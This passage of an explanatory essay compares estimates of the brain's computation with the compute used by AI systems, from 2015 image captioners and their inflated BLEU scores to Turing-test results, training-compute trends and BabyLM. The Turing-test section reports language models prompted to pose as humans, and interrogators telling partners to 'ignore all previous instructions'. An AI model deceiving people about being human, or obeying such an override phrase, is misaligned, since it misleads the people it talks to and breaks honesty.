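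Cannell contrasts this with the theory of evolved modularity, which the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made popular. They describe the mind as a collection of programs that each evolved to solve a particular problem, such as recognising faces, choosing mates or avoiding predators. If they are right, language or planning could require far more or far less computation than vision, and we couldn't find out which by studying the visual cortex.

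The best evidence for a universal learner comes from brains with unusual inputs. In an experiment published in 2000, Sharma and colleagues rewired ferrets' brains so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to edges, much like those in the visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see. Some blind people have learned to find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely with what would normally be visual cortex.

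These results show that parts of the cortex can take on new jobs, but not that they are all equally good at every job. The rewired auditory cortex didn't work as well as a normal visual cortex. Cannell suggests the surgery may have been too crude, but the auditory cortex may also have features that suit it to sound. Hearing and vision also both involve finding patterns in a stream of signals from the senses, so success at switching between them is weaker evidence about language or planning.

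Cannell also argues that the genome is too small to describe a large collection of specialised programs. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or less than one gigabyte in total. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

This means the genome can't specify each connection, but evolved modules don't require it to. A short set of instructions can produce a complicated structure, as a few lines of code can draw an intricate pattern. Many newborn animals can walk within hours, so some of their complex abilities must be mostly innate. The genome may not have room for thousands of elaborate programs, but it could easily hold enough information to give different brain regions different starting points.

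The main evidence for specialised modules is that the same brain areas appear in nearly the same places in different people and do the same jobs. Damage to one area can also cause a very specific problem, such as an inability to recognise faces. But a universal learner could produce the same pattern. The visual cortex may process images simply because signals from the eyes arrive there, and damage to an area would destroy the ability it supported, whether innate or learned.

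If these learned abilities can move, people should be able to recover from very large injuries, and some do. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a patient's brain to stop severe seizures. Carlsmith cites a study of 71 such patients. Of the 53 whose IQ scores the researchers compared, 34 had changes of less than 15 points. But disease may have damaged the removed or disconnected half before surgery, so the other half may already have taken over much of its work.

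In 2015, Cannell also pointed to the success of deep learning, in which similar networks learn to process images and speech and to play games, and concluded that brain-like AGI could be surprisingly close. The success of deep learning shows that a general learning method can produce many different abilities, but not that the brain works that way. Cannell notes that many learning algorithms can reproduce features of the visual cortex when trained on suitable images. This supports the idea that experience shapes the cortex, but it also means we can't identify the brain's algorithm from the features it produces.

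The functional estimate could hold even if Cannell is wrong about some of this, because two regions could use different algorithms and still need about the same number of operations per synapse. Regions that learn in the same way could also need very different amounts of computation if one is much more active than the other. The cortex has a fairly uniform structure, so it is reasonable to scale up from the visual cortex to the rest of the cortex, but we can infer little from this about the retina or the cerebellum, which have quite different circuits.

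About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which uses little energy, and about a fifth are in the cortex. If the cortex does most of the computing, the visual cortex's share of the computing is about five times its share of the neurons. Carlsmith's middle estimate would then fall from between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to between 2 × 10¹⁴ and 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

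## What did image captioning and text-writing systems show?

Naming the objects in a photograph is only a small part of seeing, so the computation used by an image-labelling network is weak evidence of how much a whole brain needs. In 2014, several research groups built networks that described photographs in full sentences. According to *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), researchers had long considered this difficult because a captioning system has to identify the objects, work out how they relate and express this in ordinary language. By 2015, similar networks were writing text one character at a time. These networks needed far less computation than any mainstream estimate for the brain, and some people took their success as a sign that human-like abilities might require little computation.

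### How a network writes a caption

Many earlier captioning systems either detected objects and put their names into sentence templates or searched for a suitable existing caption. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) instead joined two neural networks and trained them on photographs with human-written captions.

One is a convolutional network that has already learned to classify photographs. The researchers ignore its final answer, such as "dog", and take the list of numbers from its last hidden layer, which summarises the picture. They give this list to a recurrent network, which works through a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of the earlier steps. At each step it combines its memory h with a new input x:

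new h = f(old h, x)

The picture is the first input. The recurrent network then gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks a word, feeds it back in as the next input and repeats this until it picks a special marker that ends the sentence. The probability of a whole caption is therefore a product:

p(caption | image) = p(word 1 | image) × p(word 2 | image, word 1) × p(word 3 | image, words 1 and 2) × …

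If "a" has a probability of 0.5, "dog" has 0.2 after "a", and "running" has 0.1 after "a dog", the caption so far has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to make human-written captions more probable.

The most likely first word doesn't always lead to the most likely sentence. The program therefore uses beam search, which keeps the best few partial captions, extends each by a word, and then keeps the best few again.

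In *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, Karpathy and Li (2014) built a similar system at Stanford with a simpler recurrent network. They also trained a model to match phrases to parts of a picture, so their system could describe each part separately.

### Writing one character at a time

The next year, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) showed that a recurrent network could write text without a picture to describe. The network reads a large amount of text and learns to predict the next character. After "the ca", for example, it should give "t" and "r" high probabilities and "q" a very low one. To write, the program picks a character according to these probabilities, feeds it back into the network and predicts the next.

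Karpathy explains that ordinary networks take an input of fixed size and process it in a fixed number of steps. A recurrent network can handle text of any length because it repeats the same step for each character. This makes training slightly harder, since the network's memory at each step depends on its memory at the step before. *Understanding how to implement a character-based RNN language model* describes the usual solution, which is to "unroll" the network by treating a run of steps as successive layers, so that ordinary backpropagation works.

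Such a network has to learn what a word is, and how spelling and punctuation work, from the order of the characters alone. Karpathy's essay went viral, as Thomas (2025) recalls in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*.

### How much computation does a caption take?

We can estimate the compute needed to write one caption from the size of Karpathy and Li's system. Their recurrent network typically had 512 units, and its vocabulary for the largest set of photographs had 8,791 words. Nearly all of the network's weights connect the units to the vocabulary, because it scores every word at each step. For the image network, we use the compute range of the classifiers discussed earlier, from EfficientNet-B2 to ResNet-152, although some networks of the time needed more compute.

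| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the picture | One pass through an image classifier | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ |
| Pass the summary to the recurrent network | 4,096 × 512 weights, two FLOP each | 4 × 10⁶ |
| Choose one word | About 5 million weights, two FLOP each | 10⁷ |
| Choose ten words and the end marker | 11 × 10⁷ | 10⁸ |

Describing one picture takes a total of 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ FLOP, nearly all of it for processing the image. Beam search with seven partial captions would multiply the computation for the words by seven, but the total would still be in or near this range. A system that described one picture per second would need at most a thousandth of 10¹³ FLOP/s, the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain.

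Generating text without images takes even less computation. A character-level network with three LSTM layers of 512 units each has about 5.5 million weights, so it needs about 10⁷ FLOP per character. (An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps.) At five characters a second, a good typing speed, the network needs roughly 5 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, which a home computer from 1995 could have managed.

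Training took far more computation than writing a caption. In a second paper called *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) report that training an improved version of their captioner took over three weeks on one Nvidia K20, a graphics chip that performs at most about 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Three weeks at full speed would be about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or at least 600 million times the computation needed to write a caption. This doesn't include the image network's earlier training as a classifier. Training the captioner was still feasible for anyone who could afford one graphics card.

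### Why this looked like evidence about AGI

Karpathy recalled in an essay that his first captioning model began to produce descriptions "on the edge of making sense" within a few dozen minutes of training, even with fairly arbitrary settings. A 2015 post on the forum LessWrong linked to the essay with the summary "Latest AI success implies that strong AI may be near."

People draw on a lot of general knowledge to describe a scene, and until then almost nothing but a person could write a new, relevant sentence about a photograph. If a small network could learn to do this in weeks, it was reasonable to wonder whether the knowledge behind it also took little computation. Recurrent networks could also translate between languages, so the method didn't seem limited to one task.

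The functional method from the previous section scales a captioner's computation up to the whole brain. If describing one picture a second uses 1% of the brain's capacity, and a captioner does the same job with 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, then the whole brain's work needs only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. Ordinary graphics cards could already reach that speed in 2015, so hardware would not have been holding AGI back. But this estimate holds only if the captioner really does what a person does when describing a picture.

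### Beating people on points

Judged by automatic scores, captioning systems seemed to have already caught up with people. The most common score, BLEU, measures how many of a caption's words and short phrases also appear in reference captions written by people. BLEU-4 combines the results for sequences of one to four words. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five captions each, Vinyals and colleagues' first system got a BLEU-4 score of 27.7, while captions written by people got 21.7.

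A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference caption is "a brown dog runs along the beach".

| Caption | Matching words | Matching word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| a hound gallops beside the sea | 2 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| a brown dog runs along the bench | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 |

The first caption gets a terrible score even though it's correct, and the second, which is wrong, gets an excellent one. Using several reference captions only partly solves this problem. People phrase things in many ways, whereas a network trained to find the most probable sentence tends to use the most common phrasings.

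But Vinyals and colleagues also asked people to rate captions from 1 to 4. On Flickr8k, a smaller collection of images, their system's captions averaged 2.37 and human captions averaged 3.89.

The organisers of a 2015 captioning competition used both methods. The entry from Vinyals and colleagues at Google tied for first place with one from Microsoft.

| Measure | Google's system | Captions by people |
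|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| CIDEr, a score that gives more weight to rarer phrases | 0.943 | 0.854 |
| Judges rated it as good as a human caption or better | 27.3% | 63.8% |
| Judges thought a person wrote it | 31.7% | 67.5% |
| Average correctness, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Average detail, from 1 to 5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

Human captions ranked 13th out of 16 on BLEU-4, but judges ranked them first. Machines shouldn't be held to a standard of 100%, since judges preferred one person's caption to another's about a third of the time. Even so, Google's captions succeeded less than half as often as human ones on the two measures that decided the competition. They did better on correctness than on passing as human-written, so a typical failure may have been a dull but roughly correct caption.

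### Captions borrowed from other photographs

Vinyals and colleagues also found that 80% of their first system's top captions appeared word for word in its training data. Their competition entry kept fewer partial captions during beam search, which lowered that share to 60% and improved its scores.

If most captions are copies, a system that can only copy might do just as well. Devlin, Gupta and colleagues built one in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (2015). Given a new photograph, it finds the 50 to 200 most similar photographs among 82,783 with known captions, pools their captions, and picks the one most like the others. For a picture of a surfer, most of the pool will describe someone riding a wave, so the chosen caption probably will too.

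This system never composes a sentence, but it ranked second or third among eight automatic systems on most scores. With 40 reference captions per photograph, its CIDEr score was 0.916, slightly above the 0.910 for human captions.

Human judges rated 26.5% of the copying system's captions as good as a person's or better, compared with 34.0% for a Microsoft system that wrote its own. A version of the copying system tuned for BLEU got 27.6%. Copying worked better than writing on photographs that closely resembled the training data, and worse on unusual ones. The ability to write new sentences therefore helped mainly in cases that were rare in the test. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) suggests that a lack of variety in the data may explain why copying did so well.

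This is a serious problem for the functional estimate. If 4,096 numbers summarise each photograph, comparing a new one with all 82,783 takes about 7 × 10⁸ FLOP, so the copying system needs about as much computation as the networks that write. Putting that amount into the same formula would give the same figure for the whole brain, even though the copying system can't write.

### Invented objects and missing stories

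Some of the captioners' mistakes help show what they had learned. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) ran a version of Karpathy's captioner on photographs, including some from the news. It often named the main objects correctly but missed the physical forces at work, what the people were thinking or what was causing what. One caption reads "an airplane is parked on the tarmac at an airport". A system that had learned only which words usually go with planes might produce this caption for any plane near the ground, including one that was crashing.

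Lake and colleagues chose these examples to make a point, so we can't tell from them how common such errors were. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured a simpler kind of error, naming an object that isn't in the picture. They checked captions against lists of the objects in each photograph, using 80 types of object, and calculated

CHAIRs = captions with an invented object ÷ all captions

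For the captioners tested on the standard COCO photographs, this was between 7.4% and 17.7%. Most of them made more of these errors when the test photographs contained pairs of objects that had not appeared together in the training captions.

To find out where the errors came from, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the previous words alone. One captioner described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's first guess for the last word was "fork". Captioners that invented more objects tended to make errors like this one, which fitted common word patterns better than the picture.

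Captions with these errors could get higher automatic scores than captions without them. One system described a woman on a phone as sitting on a bench that wasn't in the image, and got a CIDEr score of 0.87. Another system left out the bench and scored 0.54. When researchers trained one captioner directly to increase its CIDEr score, the score rose from 107.6 to 117.2 (on a scale 100 times larger), but the share of captions with an invented object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

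### What fluency can hide

A fluent, relevant sentence may come from understanding a scene, from knowing which words go together or from copying. Readers can easily assume it comes from understanding, because people who write clearly about something usually understand it. *AI and its consequences for the written word* points out that inferring intelligence from well-formed text isn't logically valid, although the conclusion may still be true.

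Fluency can still be evidence of general intelligence, and Bayes' rule tells us how strong it is. If G means that a system has general intelligence and F means that it writes fluently, then

odds of G after seeing F = odds of G before × p(F | G) ÷ p(F | not G)

Suppose a generally intelligent system would almost certainly write fluently. If only one in a hundred other systems could, fluent writing would multiply the odds that a system is generally intelligent by about 100. If half could, it would only double those odds. Before 2014, one in a hundred would have seemed a sensible estimate. The copying system showed that a program could produce good captions without being able to write, so such captions were much weaker evidence of general intelligence than they had seemed.

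We can get better evidence by changing the task in ways a person would find easy. Vinyals and colleagues tested a captioner trained on COCO on a collection of Flickr photographs with descriptions written by the site's users. Its BLEU-1 score was 16, compared with 28 for a model trained on that collection. Some of the drop must come from the descriptions' different style, but a person could adapt to that after seeing a few examples.

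Lake and colleagues suggest a similar test for game-playing networks. Someone who has learned the Atari game Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, beat a friend by only a little, or teach the game to somebody else. A network trained only to maximise its score needed retraining or substantial changes to do any of these. Similarly, the captioning systems of 2015 could describe a photograph but couldn't say what would probably happen next or explain the scene to a child.

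Image captioning showed that at least one part of human behaviour has enough structure for a small network to learn. There are about 3 × 10³⁹ ways to arrange ten words from a vocabulary of 8,791, and almost none of them describe a given photograph. A network trained on one graphics card could usually find a caption that was at least roughly right, and at least a fifth of its captions were new. This did not show how much more computation a system would need to use language for any purpose a person might have.

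### Can people tell the difference now?

Language models have since become far more general. One way to test them is to see whether they can pass for human in conversation. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then has to decide which is which. Unlike someone judging a caption, the interrogator can ask anything and follow up on a suspicious answer.

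Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began with an easier version of the Turing test, in which each participant talked to only one partner for five minutes. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they found that participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time.

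In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) then used Turing's three-party design, which is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, the interrogator had up to five minutes to talk to a person and an AI system side by side. Some language models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also had a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

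They published these results in 2026 along with a longer test, in which 205 online workers played 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5.

| System | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
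| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

If interrogators couldn't tell the machine from the human, they would mistake the machine for the human 50% of the time. They did so significantly more often with GPT-4.5 when it was given a persona, in both groups of participants. Random guessing can't explain the result, because the same interrogators usually recognised ELIZA as a machine.

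These results are much stronger evidence of human-like conversation than a good caption is. They are weaker evidence of general intelligence than of human-like conversation, because few interrogators tested for intelligence. Jones and Bergen (2026) report in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons interrogators most often gave afterwards for their decisions were about style, such as a typo. Some of the most accurate decisions were based on a witness's lack of knowledge, since people now expect a machine to know more than a person does.

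Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. The Turing test therefore measures how well a machine behaves as people expect a human, and not a machine, to behave. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen argues that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" instead of intelligence. The human witnesses had no persona, and might have done better if they too had played a character.

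The models' dependence on the persona prompt is a limitation. They could act convincingly human when told how, but were much worse at working out how to do so themselves. A harder test might also catch them. The interrogators were not experts, had no reward for being right and couldn't practise with feedback. Those who typed nonsense or told their partners to ignore all previous instructions were the most accurate, though they may have been better interrogators anyway. But tripling the time didn't help people identify LLaMa, so the original result wasn't just due to a short time limit.

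### What current systems see and write

Systems that describe images still mention objects that aren't there. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) is about reducing these errors, and uses the measure that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It tests models on detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so we can't compare its scores directly with the older ones. If a model invents 2% of the objects it mentions, a caption with two objects has a 4% chance of containing an error, but a description with 20 objects has a 33% chance. A modern system could be more accurate about each object and still get a worse score.

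Writing well is also harder than writing fluently. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Two were about interactive fiction. In an August 2026 review in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra judged that AI systems could probably already make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones on sale, but clearly could not yet write a ten-hour text adventure that Cotra would consider as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, a well-known game of this type. Cotra scored the predictions with a lot of help from two AI models, so these are informed judgements, not experimental results.

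Another prediction, which Cotra had given only a 20% chance, was that AI would write a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. But several people told Cotra that agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. In a footnote, Cotra says the prediction might not come true by the end of the year because of "how poor AI agents' writing still is".

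This is only a remark, but it describes the opposite problem from that of the early captioners. They wrote better than they understood, whereas these agents could solve research problems that they couldn't explain well. Judging a system's reasoning by its prose can therefore make us underestimate it as well as overestimate it.

Today's models are also more general than the captioners were. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which Cotra thinks is not very far from what a typical ten-year-old would need. Lake and colleagues had complained in 2016 that a network needed about 924 hours of practice on each Atari game and could then do nothing else. Large gaps remain, and Cotra considered it very clear that no AI could yet organise a wedding for 100 guests by itself.

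These more general systems need much more compute to run. Cotra roughly estimates that a leading model uses 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, about 40,000 times what Karpathy and Li's recurrent network needed to choose a word. The compute used by the small networks of 2015 was therefore a very poor guide to the compute needed for systems that can hold a conversation or prove a theorem, at least as people have built them so far.

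But the new figure is still low compared with estimates for the brain. At three tokens a second, roughly the speed of speech, such a model needs about 10¹² FLOP/s, a tenth of the bottom of Carlsmith's range. A hard problem can take much more computation, because models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

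## How much computation does it take to learn what a person learns?

A leading language model may need less computation than a brain while it works, but it takes far more to train. We can estimate a person's lifetime compute by multiplying the brain's operations per second by the number of seconds from birth to adulthood. With 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to do the brain's work, and about 10⁹ seconds,

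10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

A billion seconds is about 32 years. Counting only the first 20 years would lower the total by about a third, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain's computation. Forecasters have used this total as a biological anchor, a quantity from biology used to guess how much training compute AGI will need.

### Training runs larger than a lifetime

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of a lifetime's computation by this estimate. The training compute of frontier language models has since grown about fivefold a year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

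Companies have not published how much computation they used to train the largest models of 2026, but we can estimate it from the hardware. A comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* assumes that a company used 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months. Each chip performs up to 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. The total is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

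| FLOP/s for the brain | Lifetime compute (FLOP) | Grok 4, in lifetimes | Largest 2026 models, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 10²² | 50,000 | 130,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 | 1,300 |
| 10¹⁷ (high end) | 10²⁶ | 5 | 13 |
| 2 × 10²¹ (a seven-layer network for each neuron) | 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |

The figures for AI models are rough too. According to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, Epoch AI sometimes has to infer them from a model's hardware, budget or even benchmark scores. But the conclusion would hold even if a figure were a few times too high or too low. The brain would have to perform more than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, five times the top of Carlsmith's range, for a lifetime to involve more computation than Grok 4's training.

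If a lifetime of computation were enough to produce AGI with any reasonable learning method, someone should have built it by now. As of August 2026, models could do many things that no person can, but they still couldn't do some ordinary jobs, such as Cotra's example of organising a large wedding. Current methods therefore need more than one lifetime of computation, or they lack something that more computation doesn't provide.

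On the other hand, a shortage of training compute no longer explains why nobody has built a machine that learns as well as a person. The 200,000 chips in the example could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under two hours. If researchers knew how the brain learns and could run its method efficiently on these chips, they could repeat a childhood's computation many times a day. They would still need suitable experience for the system to learn from and a way to provide it that quickly.

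More training compute doesn't always make a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI made GPT-5 state of the art with less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, mostly by training a smaller model further after it had learned to predict text.

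### Twenty, or several hundred million?

Byrnes also points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work, because the brain runs for 20 years instead of one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggested that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes thinks Karnofsky extrapolated from language models, and doesn't have a great explanation for the gap of about seven orders of magnitude.

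We can see what determines the ratio from two rules of thumb. Running a language model takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, and training it takes about 6, because the computer also has to work out how to change each weight. If the model uses N weights for each token, trains on D tokens and processes T tokens in a year of work, then

training compute ÷ a year's running compute = (6 × N × D) ÷ (2 × N × T) = 3 × D ÷ T

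The ratio of training compute to the compute for a year of work depends only on how much data the model trains on and how much it processes in that year, because the model's size cancels out. A comment on Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that a person thinks at about 13 tokens a second, or 86 million tokens in a year of 230 eight-hour days. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its ratio was about 10,000. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 use 1.3 trillion weights for each token. With 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute, they would have trained on about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens, for a ratio of about six million.

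Karnofsky's ratio of 300 million would require about 50 times as much data, so it seems too high for current models, though it could be right for a future one. But even a ratio of six million is 300,000 times the human ratio. A 2026 model is trained on as many tokens as a person would think in about two million working years.

Part of the explanation may be that software is easy to copy. Each new engineer has to learn everything from the beginning, but an AI company can train a model once and run millions of copies. If training takes six million times as much computation as running one copy for a year, running ten million copies for a year takes more computation than training did. It makes sense for a company to use much more computation for training if this makes every copy better. Companies also train small models for longer than they otherwise would, because a small model requires less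 computation every time it runs.

Copying explains why companies are willing to train on so much data, but not why the models need it. Byrnes attributes that need mainly to differences between the algorithms. This is probably true, but it leaves open which difference matters.

### Are brains undertrained?

The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that human brains learn from very little data for their size because people don't live long enough to get more. His argument depends on compute-optimal scaling, the study of how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger network and more data.

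Researchers measure how badly a language model predicts text with a number called the loss. A common formula for it is

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and experiments determine the other five values. E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, because text isn't fully predictable. The second term is large when the network is too small, and the third is large when it has seen too little data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so with a fixed budget, doubling the network means halving the data. The best choice is somewhere in between.

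The best ratio of training tokens to weights for Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, was about 20 to 1. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 had more than twice as many weights but trained on fewer than two tokens per weight.

If we treat the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as weights, training them on 20 tokens each would take 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A person who took in ten tokens a second would need more than six million years to get through them. In 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, the same person would take in only one token for every 10,000 synapses. Early humans couldn't live for millions of years, but evolution could still improve their learning by giving them larger brains, since a larger network usually learns more from each example.

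This could explain why the human ratio is so low. But it makes the brain's low lifetime compute harder to explain, because a network far from the best balance should waste much of its training compute. For 10²⁴ FLOP, the Chinchilla rule recommends a model with about 90 billion weights, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. That is only slightly larger than Chinchilla, which could do very little of an adult's work. The brain apparently gets much better results from the same amount of computation, despite dividing it between weights and data in a way that is very inefficient under the rule.

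Byrnes thinks there is some truth in Shulman's argument but doubts that it explains most of the difference, partly because the brain may store far less information than its number of synapses suggests. Byrnes originally guessed 10¹¹ bits and later allowed for about ten times more. Using 10¹¹ in place of the number of synapses reduces the ideal training time to about 6,000 years, still much longer than a lifetime. People also tend to plateau in skills they practise, whereas a badly undertrained network should keep improving. This evidence is not clear-cut, because ageing also affects performance.

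Byrnes's other objection, that a rule for language models probably doesn't apply to the brain, seems the most serious. The rule varies even among language models. Many recent ones use only some of their weights for each token. According to Nesov, the best number of tokens per active weight is about three times higher when a model uses one weight in eight, and six times higher when it uses one in thirty. The brain differs from a language model much more than these models differ from each other.

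In the comments on Byrnes's post, Cannell compared GPT-3 with only the brain's language areas. If these areas perform 10¹³ operations a second, they perform 10²² in a lifetime, about a thirtieth of GPT-3's training compute. They also learn from at least 100 times less data than GPT-3 did. Cannell's explanation is similar to Shulman's: the brain can add synapses easily but has little experience to learn from, while AI companies have had plenty of text but limited memory on their chips. Byrnes replied that a larger network is not the key to human intelligence.

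AI companies may soon be more like the brain in having little data for the amount of computation they can do. Nesov expects them to start running short of training data in 2027, and estimates that the largest models of 2031 will have only a fifteenth of the new data they could use. Companies could train on the same text several times and build larger networks than the usual rule recommends. The shortage would also give them a strong reason to find methods that learn more from each example (improving "sample efficiency").

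### What evolution had already learned

Lifetime compute leaves out whatever knowledge a person inherits through evolution. The genome holds 750 megabytes, which limits how much this could be. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion weights in total. Even at four bits each, they would fill nearly 7,000 genomes.

The genome therefore can't contain anything like the knowledge in a language model, such as a large vocabulary or a library of facts, and most of it isn't about the brain. But it could easily contain an excellent method of learning. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have yet to discover, and that the human brain shows this core exists. A reply on the Alignment Forum objects that the brain seems far more complex than language models, and that researchers took many years to develop a modern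 language model even though a 30-page guide could explain its core. The genome has enough space for about 8,000 guides of that length.

But short instructions can still be very hard to find, like the combination of a safe. If evolution's search was this hard, the computation in a person's lifetime could be a tiny part of the computation it took to produce human intelligence. Forecasters have treated evolution's computation as a separate biological anchor.

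Byrnes mostly rejects the view that people learn well mainly because evolution, in effect, trained the brain's learning algorithm over millions of lifetimes. Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned some things, such as how the brain's networks are arranged and how fast they learn, but thinks a small team of programmers could find good enough settings by trial and error. The genome's small size fits Byrnes's view but doesn't prove it, since even a few settings can be hard to find if they work only in the right combination.

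According to Transformer, companies use a lot of computation on experiments to find the best way to train a model before they start the final run. Training compute usually covers only that final run, just as lifetime compute covers only one life. If we add evolution to the human total, we should also add decades of AI research, including failed experiments, to the machine total. Neither total would then measure how much computation a good learning method needs once somebody has found it.

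### Words heard and words read

People also learn from far fewer words than models do. An English-speaking child has taken in about 100 million words by age 12 or 13. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times the child's total. If the estimate of 1.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens for the largest 2026 models is right, they were trained on more than a million times as many words as the child has taken in.

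Children get much of their information from seeing, touching and moving, so a word count doesn't measure everything they learn from. But this can't explain the whole difference in how many words children and models need to learn language, because children who are born blind also learn to speak. A language model also knows far more about law, chemistry or Portuguese than a 13-year-old does, and some of its extra reading goes into knowledge that no single person has. To compare sample efficiency fairly, we would need to know how many words a model needs to learn only what the child knows.

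Since 2023, researchers have tried to answer this question through the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train the best language model on a child-sized amount of text. The standard tracks allow 100 million or 10 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) explains that the organisers want cheaper training methods and models that scientists can use to study how people learn.

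Competitors mostly do better by getting more practice out of each sentence. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words using the words on both sides. Researchers can hide different words each time the model sees a sentence, so the same sentence provides new practice. The winning method also changed which words it hid as training went on. Other strong entries combined masked training with next-word prediction.

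One of the main tests is BLiMP, which measures knowledge of grammar. It contains pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "the dogs near the house bark" and "the dogs near the house barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The challenge also tests some knowledge of the world and the ability to keep track of objects in a story, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data* finds these tests noisier. A good BabyLM score is therefore evidence that a network can learn much of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. It doesn't show that the network knows what a 12-year-old knows or could converse like one.

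The text also only roughly resembles a child's experience. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), it includes speech to children and subtitles from children's television, but also phone conversations between adults and simplified Wikipedia articles. Models may go through the text ten times, while a child hears most sentences once.

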